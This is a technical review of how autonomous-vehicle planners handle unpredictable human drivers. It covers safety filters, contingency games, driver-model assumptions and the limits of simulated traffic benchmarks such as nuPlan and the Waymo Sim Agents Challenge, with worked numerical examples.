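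In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object that RSS leaves out causation. A driver who brakes later than the rules require has broken a rule even if prompt braking wouldn't have prevented the crash.

Their alternative measures how much one road user restricts another's options. Let A be the share of the human's possible actions that avoid a collision. The ego vehicle's causal responsibility for what happens to the human is

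(A if the ego vehicle does what is expected − A given what it actually does) / (A if it does what is expected).

If 80% of the human's actions are safe when the ego vehicle keeps its lane, but only 20% are safe when it cuts in, the measure is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. A value of 1 means the human has no safe action left, and a negative value means the ego vehicle left the human more safe actions than expected. The measure captures something that RSS misses, but someone still has to decide what the ego vehicle was expected to do. George and colleagues suggest RSS as one source for that expectation.

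Any model that ties responsibility to rules must also cover drivers who break one rule to prevent a crash. RSS does this through its fifth rule, which sometimes requires a car to depart from the normal traffic rules. Mobileye's web page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains that if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must swerve into the next lane, even across lane markings, as long as this causes no other collision. The fifth rule doesn't settle cases in which every available action causes a collision.

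RSS is easier to defend as a definition of duty than as support for Mobileye's statement that the car will never cause an accident. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes several meanings of responsibility, including causal responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome, and role-responsibility, which means having a duty. Legal liability requires both. RSS defines a duty that engineers can build into a car and check before it drives, and a court can ask afterwards whether a breach of that duty caused the crash. But a car that brakes hard for a good reason, and is hit by a driver following too closely, has done its duty and is still among the causes of the collision.

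RSS and its critics both ask how responsibility ought to fall. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, instead estimate how drivers share the work of avoiding collisions in practice. They define responsibility as a driver's willingness to depart from what they want to do so that everyone stays safe. Their model finds the controls that minimise

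Σ γ_i × (u_i − u_i^des)²,

subject to a safety constraint that all the drivers share. (The full version has small extra terms and lets the constraint give way slightly.) Here u_i is what driver i does and u_i^des is what they would do on an empty road. A low weight γ_i means that the driver gives way more. If two drivers have to slow down by a combined 3 m/s² and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the first brakes at 0.6 and the second at 2.4.

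A neural network learns the weights from recorded traffic, adjusting them until the calculated controls match the real ones. Remy and colleagues trained and tested it on five minutes of traffic at one intersection. In the case they examine most closely, a driver who arrived later took more of the responsibility, as one would expect. One version of the model predicted positions over the next second with an average error of 21 centimetres, compared with 41 for assuming that everyone does what they want. A similar network without the responsibility weights had an error of only 14 centimetres, so the benefit of the weights is that people can interpret them.

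Nobody can check those weights directly, because the recordings contain no true values for responsibility. Most of the cars were travelling at a constant speed, and two versions of the model learned to give everyone the same weight in every scene. The estimates depend on the assumption that every driver wanted to travel at 10 m/s, so someone who preferred to drive slowly would look considerate. Because the weights describe what people did, a driver who regularly forced others to brake would be assigned little responsibility for safety. A planner that used the weights as limits on other drivers' behaviour would rely on cooperation, which a worst-case guarantee is not supposed to require.

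## Guarantees that depend on a model of the driver

A safety filter can also plan for a milder worst case by ignoring actions that a driver model rates as very unlikely. This gives the ego vehicle more road to use. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle followed a human-driven car, both at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle could brake at 4 m/s² and the human at 8 m/s², so any gap under 25 metres was unsafe. If the filter only has to allow for the human braking at up to 5 m/s², the human needs 40 metres to stop, and the smallest safe gap falls to 10 metres.

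The model may be wrong, however, and a filter that relies on it completely can fail whenever the driver does something unexpected. Without the model, the filter blocks ordinary merges. Most compromises adjust how heavily the filter relies on the model during the encounter, based on how the driver has behaved so far.

### Trust that depends on how well the model fits

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built a filter that narrows the human's allowed actions when a driver behaves as a game predicts and widens them again when the driver doesn't. The game is an open-loop Stackelberg game with noisy rationality. The ego vehicle doesn't know the driver's role, leader or follower, or their rationality parameter β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. Since a low β means nearly random choices, it also indicates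 that the model fits badly. The filter repeats these steps:

1. It solves the game twice, once with the human as leader and once as follower, to find how probable each of a set of candidate paths is for every combination of role and β.
2. It compares the driver's recent motion with the model's predictions and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination.
3. It averages the predictions over all the combinations and drops any candidate path whose probability is not above 0.001.
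4. It finds the most extreme acceleration and steering in the paths that remain. These become the limits on what the human may do.
5. It looks up the unsafe set for those limits in a precomputed bank, and overrides the planner if the car reaches the edge of that set.

In an invented example, the human is driving ahead of the ego vehicle, and there are only two possibilities, a driver who fits the model and one who acts at random:

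| Driver's next action | Fits the model | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Speeds up gently** | 19% | 20% |
| **Holds speed** | 60% | 20% |
| **Brakes at 2 m/s²** | 20% | 20% |
| **Brakes at 5 m/s²** | 0.999% | 20% |
| **Brakes at 8 m/s²** | 0.001% | 20% |

The ego vehicle starts with even odds on its model of the driver, and the odds in favour of the model triple each time the driver holds speed. After four observations they are 81 to 1, and the predicted chance of the driver braking at 8 m/s² is about 0.24%. After five they are 243 to 1, and the chance is 0.08%, which is below the filter's 0.1% threshold. The filter then stops accounting for braking that hard, and the smallest gap it allows falls from 25 metres to 10.

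Tian and colleagues simulated merges into a roundabout and highway lane changes, with 20 runs for each kind of driver. The table gives the override rate, which measures how often the safety controller was in charge during a run:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, narrowed | Highway, full worst case | Highway, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the game** | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
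| **Follows it noisily** | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| **Ignores it (constant controls)** | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter allowed a collision. With drivers who followed the game, narrowing the limits raised the ego vehicle's payoff by 28% in the roundabout and 24% on the highway. With the driver whose constant controls represented distraction, the filter widened the limits almost to the full set, and the payoff barely rose.

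Tian and colleagues also removed one part of the model at a time. A version that inferred the driver's role but assumed that the driver always followed the game collided with the distracted driver in five of 20 runs. A version that measured how well the model fit the driver but assumed that drivers ignore the ego vehicle never collided. But it treated cooperation as erratic driving, so its override rate with a driver who followed the game was 24.7, no better than when assuming the full worst case.

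Each simulated driver was of one type for the whole run, so the filter had time to recognise the distracted one. The simulations did not include the harder case of a driver who follows the game for several seconds and then does something else.

Tian and colleagues then replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the ego vehicle. Their benchmark was the smallest unsafe set their method could have produced if it had known the most extreme controls the other driver was about to use. The narrowed set exceeded this benchmark by much less than the full worst-case set did, and it flagged fewer encounters as unsafe. Real drivers sometimes entered even the benchmark set, so a filter of this kind would still interrupt some ordinary driving.

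On average, the narrowed set was larger than the benchmark, which Tian and colleagues take as evidence that it still protects the car. But a set that is larger on average can still leave out a critical emergency stop. A more direct test would count how often drivers went beyond the predicted limits.

### A predictable driver who suddenly brakes

Suppose the driver in the example above has held a steady speed for several seconds. The filter has dropped the hardest braking, and the ego vehicle is following at 12 metres. A dog then runs into the road, and the driver brakes at 8 m/s².

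That single observation raises the probability that the driver acts at random from 0.4% to about 99%, and the filter puts hard braking back into the set. Even if the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at 4 m/s², in the same instant, it hits the car ahead about 2.4 seconds later, moving almost 10 m/s (35 km/h) faster than that car. Faster learning wouldn't have helped, because the ego vehicle was already too close when the braking began. The same can happen in a merge if the driver behind has been easing off and then accelerates once the ego vehicle is partly in the lane.

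The proof behind the filter is still correct, but it establishes only that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision if the human's actions stay within the narrowed limits for the period the check covers, which is two seconds in Tian and colleagues' tests. The driver broke that condition, so the proof no longer provides any protection. The stronger claim, that the ego vehicle could avoid a collision whatever the driver did, had already stopped being true when the gap fell below 25 metres, while the driver was still behaving normally. The narrowed limits allowed gaps between 10 and 25 metres, at which the hardest braking causes a crash unless the ego vehicle can steer around the other car.

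Tian and colleagues' check also holds the limits fixed while it looks ahead, although the ego vehicle's beliefs may change in that time. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) include those changes in the reachability calculation. The opponent in their zero-sum game can mislead the ego vehicle to keep it uncertain, then exploit that uncertainty later. The only restriction is that each action must fit some type of road user to which the ego vehicle currently assigns at least a minimum probability. They call this the "inference hypothesis", and their proof that the ego vehicle can reach its goal safely depends on it.

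In one simulation, a person crossing the road was either walking or riding a Segway, and the minimum probability was 20%. Hu and colleagues also tested a person who broke the hypothesis by taking actions that fitted only a type with a probability as low as 5%. These are the results of 1,000 runs in each condition:

| Planner | Failures, hypothesis true | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time, hypothesis true |
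|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the most likely type** | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| **Contingency planner, ignores types below 20%** | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| **Deception Game** | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| **Always guards against both types** | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

While the hypothesis held, the Deception Game planner was as safe as the most cautious planner and about 1.5 seconds faster. When the person violated the hypothesis, it failed in 33 runs, nearly as often as the contingency planner. The cautious planner still had no failures because it always allowed for both types, but it too would lose its guarantee if someone moved faster than the assumed Segway limit.

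### Learning a driver's limits from their driving

The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) learns each driver's limits from the accelerations the ego vehicle observes, whereas Tian and colleagues start with a model of why people drive as they do. The planner encloses the observed accelerations in an ellipse, which represents what the driver is likely to do next. In the paper's tests, the initial ellipse was deliberately too small, covering only about 0.2 m/s² of acceleration or braking and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Whenever a driver does something outside the ellipse, the planner enlarges it to include the new action, and never shrinks it.

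The planner uses the ellipse to compute a forward reachable set, which contains everywhere the driver could be over the next four seconds. In that time, an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² can move a car only 1.6 metres from its constant-speed position, whereas 3 m/s² can move it 24 metres. The planner then computes two paths for the ego vehicle. The nominal path avoids the positions other cars would occupy if they held their velocity, and the contingency path avoids the whole reachable set. The two paths are identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so the ego vehicle will have started along whichever one it needs.

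Yang and colleagues tested this on a cut-in from recorded highway traffic, in which a car changes lane, pauses, and abruptly continues across as the ego vehicle approaches. They varied the starting distance in 11 steps and ran each three times:

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned limits, two paths** | 0% | 1.5 m | 19.3 m/s |
| **Learned limits, one path** | 0% | 5.6 m | 14.3 m/s |
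| **Limits fixed at 3 m/s², two paths** | 0% | 6.5 m | 15.8 m/s |
| **Constant-velocity forecast only** | 27% | 0.3 m | 19.9 m/s |

The planner with learned limits and two paths drove almost as fast as the one that trusted the forecast, but without its nine collisions. Learning alone didn't produce the higher speed, since the planner with one path used the same updates and was the slowest, though it also used a different solver. All 33 runs repeated nearly the same cut-in, so they provide little evidence about other manoeuvres. The fixed limit of 3 m/s² is far gentler than an emergency stop, although Yang and colleagues call the planner that uses it the "worst-case" version.

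Yang and colleagues prove that a safe path continues to exist, but only if more than four seconds pass between one enlargement of the ellipse and the next. Even then, the proof doesn't cover plans made in the last four seconds before an enlargement. A sudden manoeuvre therefore invalidates the guarantee for the seconds before it, and the ego vehicle can't know this at the time. The proof also requires path curves of at least degree 50 for a horizon of this length, while the tests used degree 10. Yang and colleagues expect the result to extend to other ways of describing the path.

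They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned set, and rely on updates to deal with new behaviour. In the braking example, an update would also come too late here. A few seconds of steady driving provide very little evidence of how hard someone will brake in an emergency. An engineer could include the hardest possible braking in the initial ellipse, but the ellipse never shrinks, so the planner would always have to allow for braking that hard.

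### A safe continuation for each hypothesis

The two paths in that planner are an example of *contingency planning*. The ego vehicle commits only to a first stretch of path, from which it has a safe continuation for each hypothesis about the other driver. The plan is a tree whose branches share this first stretch and separate at the *branching time*, the predicted time at which the planner can identify the correct hypothesis.

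Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s. A car 20 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 12 m/s and may move into the ego vehicle's lane. If the ego vehicle will know after one second whether the car is moving over, it can hold its speed until then. The gap shrinks by 8 metres in that second and, if the car moves over, by another 8 metres while the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² to match its speed, leaving 4 metres. If the ego vehicle won't know for two seconds, it would need 24 metres if it waited that long to brake, so it has to start slowing down before it knows.

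The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of branching time as a central difficulty. A planner that branches too early may commit to one outcome while another is still possible. Branching late makes the planner cautious, because it has to stay ready for conflicting outcomes for longer.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, combine this tree with a game. For each hypothesis θ, such as "the driver wants to merge", there is a separate modelled human with their own costs, who best responds to the ego vehicle's branch for that hypothesis. The ego vehicle minimises its expected cost,

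Σ b(θ) × J_A(ego plan for θ, human plan for θ),

where b(θ) is the current probability of the hypothesis and J_A is the ego vehicle's cost. Every branch must avoid a collision, and the ego vehicle's controls must be the same in every branch before the branching time. The solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

The probabilities affect only the expected cost. A hypothesis with a probability of 2% has little effect on which trunk has the lowest expected cost, but its branch must still be free of collisions. Tian and colleagues' filter, by contrast, stops protecting against an action once the action's probability is low enough.

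A planner that branches immediately effectively commits to the most likely hypothesis, while one that branches only at the end of the plan needs a single path that works for all of them. Peters and colleagues estimate a branching time in between by predicting how soon the human's movements would make one hypothesis nearly certain. They simulated a pedestrian crossing the road and a highway overtaking manoeuvre, from 70 starting positions and with five levels of noise in the model of human behaviour. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed in fewer than 1% of runs. The contingency game also achieved lower values of the cost function than a planner that expected never to learn the person's intention.

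But the simulated people always behaved according to one of the planner's hypotheses. Peters and colleagues list the fixed set of hypotheses as a limitation and call for tests in which intentions change in more complex ways. The 2025 paper *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* adds a strategic layer above the contingency game but leaves uncertainty about other road users' dynamics and objectives to future work.

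The missing hypothesis can be a small variation on one the planner has considered. In the example above, the ego vehicle has a safe continuation if the other car moves over and keeps going at 12 m/s. If the driver moves over after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 50 metres to stop and has 21. Adding a branch for this case would restore safety, but the ego vehicle would have to slow down much earlier.

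A safe branch also guarantees safety only until it ends, so Zheng and colleagues recommend ending each one in a state from which a safety filter can keep the car safe from then on. They also point out that a fallback can't help if the car detects a problem too late to avoid a failure.

### Certain, probabilistic and empirical claims

"Safe" can mean three different things in this research, and a driver who suddenly brakes outside the predicted limits affects each of them differently:

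| Kind of claim | What it promises | Effect of the sudden braking |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | No collision as long as everyone stays within stated limits | The condition is false, so the promise no longer applies |
| **Probabilistic** | A collision has at most a stated probability, under stated assumptions | The promise holds only if the probability accounts for such drivers |
| **Empirical** | A certain number of collisions occurred in a certain number of runs | The count is informative only if the runs included such drivers |

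Tian, Hu, Yang and their respective colleagues all give guarantees that hold with certainty if a condition about the driver is met. These are easy to confuse with probabilistic guarantees. Zheng and colleagues, for example, class the Deception Game's guarantee as probabilistic, although its proof rules out failure completely as long as the inference hypothesis holds.

Tian and colleagues' filter drops every path with a probability of 0.1% or less, but this doesn't guarantee that the chance of a collision is at most 0.1%, because the probabilities of the dropped paths add up. A hundred paths at 0.09% each can have a combined probability of 9%. The probabilities also come from the driver model, so they are wrong whenever the model is.

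A probabilistic guarantee has to specify the period it covers. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) allows for errors in a robot's estimates of its surroundings and position, but not for unpredictable drivers. Its method keeps the robot safe with a chosen probability at each instant, but the paper doesn't establish that probability for a whole journey. If the probability were 99% at each instant and errors were independent, the chance of staying safe through 100 instants would be only 37%. Errors at neighbouring instants are usually correlated, which would raise that figure, but the guarantee for single instants isn't enough to calculate by how much.

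Measured collision rates include the effects of delays and software faults that a proof may leave out, but 20 independent runs without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 14% per run. After 1,000 such runs, the upper limit is about 0.3%, and it applies only to drivers like the simulated ones.

Engineers can use a guarantee that depends on a driver's behaviour to bound the collision rate if they measure how often drivers break its assumptions. If the ego vehicle is sure to avoid a collision whenever a driver stays within the predicted limits, and drivers leave those limits in one encounter in 10,000, then the collision rate is at most one in 10,000 encounters. Zheng and colleagues mention *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that can use past data to set limits that contain new behaviour with a chosen probability. It assumes that new encounters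 resemble those in the data. A car that uses narrower limits to merge into smaller gaps changes its encounters, so its engineers would have to measure how often drivers leave the limits when responding to that car.

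## Tests in simulated traffic

A simulator can put a planner through thousands of merges without endangering anyone, and can repeat the same merge with a different planner. What the results are worth depends on how the other simulated drivers behave. Developers use four kinds:

| Kind | How the other cars move | What one does when the ego vehicle merges ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Log replay** | They repeat recorded trajectories | Carries on as recorded, even into the ego vehicle |
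| **Rule-based follower** | A formula sets their speed from the gap ahead | Ignores the ego vehicle until it is in the lane, then brakes |
| **Learned agent** | A neural network trained on recorded traffic picks their next movement | Behaves roughly as drivers in the recordings did |
| **Game-playing agent** | They choose by payoff, for example with level-k reasoning | Responds according to its payoffs and depth of reasoning |

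### Why log replay can't judge an interactive planner

Log replay is the most realistic option as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded car did. If it does something else, the other cars still move as they did in response to the recorded car.

Suppose the ego vehicle merges 15 metres ahead of a replayed car that is travelling 5 m/s faster. Nobody merged in the recording, so the replayed car holds its speed and the simulator counts a crash after 3 seconds. A real driver could avoid the crash by braking at 2 m/s², which would remove the extra speed in 2.5 seconds and close the gap by only 6.25 metres. The remaining 8.75 metres would give the driver up to 1.75 seconds to react before braking.

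The error can also favour the planner. If the recorded driver slowed down to let someone in, the replayed car slows down at the same moment whatever the ego vehicle does. A planner that forces its way in then benefits from a slowdown it didn't cause. Either way, the ego vehicle can't influence the replayed cars, so the test can't show whether the planner correctly predicts its influence on other drivers.

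*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem by giving the ego vehicle a new path in 2,636 recorded scenes while the other cars replayed their original movements. The ego vehicle collided in 83% of the scenes, which isn't a typical rate because the researchers chose paths that would cause conflicts. When learned traffic models controlled the other cars instead, five of the six models avoided more than three quarters of the collisions that those cars had caused during replay, so most of the conflicts were avoidable.

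Some researchers try to correct for this by counting only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. For the policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with 30 minutes of human driving, this lowers the collision rate in log replay from 2.0% to 0.7%. But excluding every collision in which the ego vehicle is hit from behind would also exclude those it caused by merging two metres ahead of a much faster car. Cornelisse and colleagues consider how to test collisions fairly an unsolved problem.

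### Simulated drivers who respond

The most common rule-based follower is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000. It sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, s\*, combines a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking.

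IDM works well for following a car in the same lane, but badly for merging. In the merge above, the faster car, driven by IDM, doesn't react while the ego vehicle is still edging over, because the ego vehicle isn't yet the car ahead. Once it is, the faster car brakes too hard. At its preferred speed of 20 m/s, with typical settings of s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², its desired gap is 67 metres and the actual gap is 15, so the formula gives braking of about 20 m/s². That is roughly twice what a real car can do, and simulators have to cap it. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes both faults in nuPlan, the simulator used to test BIBeR. A planner that relies on nudging other drivers to open a gap therefore gets no response from such traffic until the ego vehicle is in front, and then the response is too strong.

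nuPlan's IDM cars also stay on the centre line of their lanes, and its pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

Learned agents can respond to cars in other lanes. SMART, the model that Hagedorn and colleagues added to nuPlan, works much like a language model, dividing movement into half-second pieces and predicting the next piece from a vocabulary of 1,024. Over eight seconds, its predictions were on average 0.75 metres from the recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. To make the runs repeatable, however, Hagedorn and colleagues always used the most probable piece, which leaves out the unlikely behaviour that matters most in a safety test.

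Researchers have used game-playing agents to test vehicle controllers for a decade. Li and colleagues cited an estimate that autonomous cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate that they are as reliable as human drivers. They built simulated highway traffic so that engineers could compare and tune controllers before putting them on the road. Each simulated driver notices whether each of five neighbouring cars is close, at a normal distance or far away, and whether it is approaching, keeping its distance or moving away. With the driver's own lane, that makes 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible observations. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy for each level in turn. In scenarios with up to 30 cars, Li and colleagues compared two published controllers and used the results to tune one of them.

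Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, extended the approach to a network of 15 junctions without signals. Reinforcement learning was too slow for so many possible situations, so they computed level-k decisions by search and trained a policy to imitate them. They mixed drivers of different levels to represent different driving styles.

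The two simulators also used different level-0 rules. On the highway, a level-0 driver brakes for the car ahead and otherwise carries on. At the junctions, it treats every other car as stationary, so it drives aggressively, as if everyone else will give way. "Level-1 traffic" therefore means something different in each simulator, and a controller that is safe in one could fail in the other.

### What the benchmarks score

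Each nuPlan scenario starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds. The score falls to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road, however well it did on progress and comfort. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) explains that nuPlan has two closed-loop scores, a non-reactive one that uses log replay and a reactive one that uses IDM traffic.

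*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports each planner's success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero, as well as its average score. The success rate distinguishes a planner that scores 93 in every scenario from one that also averages 93 but scores 100 in most scenarios and crashes in 7%. On a set of hard scenarios, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed succeeded in 81% and Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human driving, in 84%. The failures include severe collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and making almost no progress.

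Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Val14, the usual test set, has about 1,100 scenes of 14 types. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, Test14-hard's developers ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 on which it performed worst. This selection gives other planners an advantage over PDM-Closed on Test14-hard.

The interPlan benchmark makes recorded scenes harder, for example by adding cars. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) used all 335 scenarios, while Hagedorn and colleagues used 30 lane changes, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic.

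Two successors to nuPlan's reactive mode appeared in late 2025. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM with SMART. Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model only for the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and direction. The other cars replay their recorded movements. The best planner in SMART traffic was *CaRL* (2025), which was trained by reinforcement learning in IDM traffic. It scored 90 on Val14 and 82 on Test14-hard, compared with 89 and 74 for PDM-Closed.

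### Measuring realism

The best-known measure of whether simulated drivers behave like people comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, run by the robotaxi company Waymo. In the task described in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a traffic model is given one second of a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software compares these with the recording on features such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and distance to the edge of the road. For each feature, it builds a histogram from the 32 versions and looks up the probability of the recorded value. For example, if a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same band as the real one, the model gets about 0.25 for speed at that moment. The final score is a weighted average over all the features.

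Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The top scores are very close. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a version of SMART refined with reinforcement learning.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found that an exact copy of the recorded driving scored only 0.82 on a sample without collisions or departures from the road, while random driving scored 0.45. Collisions and departures from the road make up half the score. In a random sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of recorded trajectories appeared to include a collision and 16.3% a departure from the road, mostly because of labelling errors. A policy that copied the human driving but left out these events scored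 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The score also leaves out timing, which decides whether a merge works.

A bigger problem for testing planners is that entrants also simulate the ego vehicle. Waymo requires separate models for the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic, so that the traffic could in principle be used with another planner, but the challenge doesn't test this. Zhang and colleagues tested it with the altered ego paths from *ReactSim-Bench*. When SMART controlled every vehicle, other cars caused 0.0125 collisions with the ego vehicle per scene. When the ego vehicle followed an altered path, they caused 0.142, or about one for every seven scenes. Part of the increase comes from the paths, which were chosen to force a reaction. But a model called CATK, which imitated the recordings slightly better than SMART, was slightly worse at reacting. A high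 realism score therefore doesn't guarantee that simulated drivers will respond sensibly to an unfamiliar planner. In scenes this difficult, a tester would also have to separate the planner's mistakes from the traffic's.

### Searching for failures

Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary simulated driving, so testers look for them deliberately. The easiest way is to select difficult recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies on the 200 hardest interactions they could find, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

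*Adversarial scenario search* goes further and changes what another driver does until the planner crashes or nearly crashes. The other driver plays the same role as the opponent in a reachability calculation, but the search tests one particular planner and needs no table of states. An unrestricted search soon finds a driver who swerves into the ego vehicle when it has nowhere to go, which says little about the planner. A search can avoid this by penalising unlikely behaviour, for example by choosing the behaviour b that minimises

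smallest gap(b) − λ ln P(b),

where P(b) is the probability of the behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. In an invented example, a driver who holds speed (probability 90%) leaves a gap of 9 metres, one who accelerates to close the gap (5%) leaves 1 metre, and one who swerves into the ego vehicle (0.01%) overlaps it by 1 metre. With λ at 1 metre, the three score about 9.1, 4.0 and 8.2, so the search returns the driver who accelerates. With λ at zero, it returns the swerve.

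Recent methods use generative traffic models to keep the behaviour plausible. Peng and colleagues describe how developers steer diffusion models with hand-written costs, rewards or guidance from a language model. LD-Scene, a 2025 system, uses language-model guidance to generate adversarial scenarios. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched instead for weaknesses in the simulated traffic. They used a planner to propose new paths for the ego vehicle, discarded those that left the road or involved too little interaction, and checked the rest by hand.

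A search for failures in simulation can show that a planner fails in a particular encounter, but it can't measure how often such encounters happen. Turning its results into a crash rate requires P(b), the probability that other drivers behave in a given way, which comes from a driver model that may be wrong about rare behaviour. A search that finds no failures may have missed them.

### When the planner and the traffic share a model

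The main objection to simulated tests is that they can be circular, because a planner looks safe when the simulated drivers follow the model it uses to predict them.

In the merge game with a rationality parameter of 0.3, the planner's model gives a 96.4% chance that the human yields to a merging car. If the simulator draws its drivers from the same model, 3.6% of simulated merges end in a crash. If one real driver in ten never yields and the rest fit the model, the real crash rate would be 13.2%, but more runs in the same simulator would only give a more precise estimate of the 3.6%.

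Published tests are often somewhat circular in this way. In those of Fisac and colleagues, for example, the simulated human was given the ego vehicle's short-term plan. *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (Nour, Sarkar and Zaki, 2026) reports that a game-theoretic planner reduced conflicts near a simulated lane closure by 35%. The planner computes a Nash equilibrium for the merging car and the car behind it, and both cars appear to follow it. That is a reasonable test of two automated cars running the same software, but it doesn't show what would happen if a human were driving the car behind.

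One remedy is to test the planner with drivers that follow a different model. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, each kind of policy did best with the partners it had trained with. Their self-play policy, trained without human data, collided in 1.0% of tests with copies of itself and 2.7% of tests with replayed humans, or 2.1% counting only collisions it caused. Policies trained among replayed humans caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with replayed humans, but collided in 0.8–1.2% of tests with copies of themselves.

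Another is to use a varied population, as Tian, Li and colleagues did with their mix of levels. This helps only if some drivers behave in ways the planner does not allow for. A planner that already allows for levels 0, 1 and 2 is barely tested by meeting all three, but a driver who ignores the ego vehicle, like the distracted one used to test the confidence-aware safety filter, does challenge it.

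Developers can also calibrate the simulated drivers to recorded traffic, but the calibration has to cover the interaction under test. Nour and colleagues took their traffic settings from a model of Dublin's M50 motorway that other researchers had fitted to real data. But during a lane change, the game replaces those settings for the cars involved, so the calibrated model no longer determines how they interact.

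### How far the rankings change

Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners in both IDM traffic and learned SMART traffic. On Val14, nearly every planner scored lower in SMART traffic, typically by three to five points, but only one pair swapped ranks. On Test14-hard, two pairs did. In these scenes, IDM traffic gave planners higher scores than SMART traffic but had little effect on their ranking.

The planners ranked very differently when changing lanes in dense traffic. DTPP, which predicts how others will respond to its plans, fell from second place to ninth as its score dropped from 73 to 24. A planner that simply follows the car ahead using IDM rose from fourth to first, with a score of 53, partly because rule-based planners tend not to change lanes when there is no room. There were only ten of these scenarios, so the exact order means little, but some of the drops are hard to dismiss, with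 two planners falling from 61 to zero.

CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29 in the same scenarios. Hagedorn and colleagues see this as a sign that CaRL depends on the IDM traffic it trained with. That may partly explain the drop, but the scores of planners trained on recorded driving also fell sharply, and CaRL's scores improved in light and medium traffic.

Replacing IDM with a different learned model can even reverse the conclusion. Peng and colleagues tested several of the same planners on Test14-hard with their diffusion agents:

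| Planner | IDM, then SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | IDM, then diffusion agents (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **PDM-Closed** (rules) | 76, then 74 | 75, then 67 |
| **Diffusion Planner** (imitation) | 68, then 63 | 69, then 76 |
| **PlanTF** (imitation) | 59, then 58 | 60, then 73 |
| **Recorded human path** | 69, then 64 | 69, then 86 |

The two studies' IDM scores differ by at most about a point, so the disagreement comes from the learned traffic. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by 8 points among the diffusion agents.

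The last row suggests a reason. The recorded human path can't adapt, so it should score well only if the surrounding traffic also stays close to the recording. It scored 86 among the diffusion agents, probably in part because many of the cars around them were still replaying their recorded movements. Such traffic favours planners that imitate recorded drivers. Peng and colleagues present their benchmark as the fairer test of interaction, but the score of 86 could mean that their traffic reacts less to the ego vehicle than SMART does. Neither study compared its simulated drivers with people responding to an automated car, so we can't tell from the scores alone which ranking would hold on a road.

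## Which games fit recorded traffic

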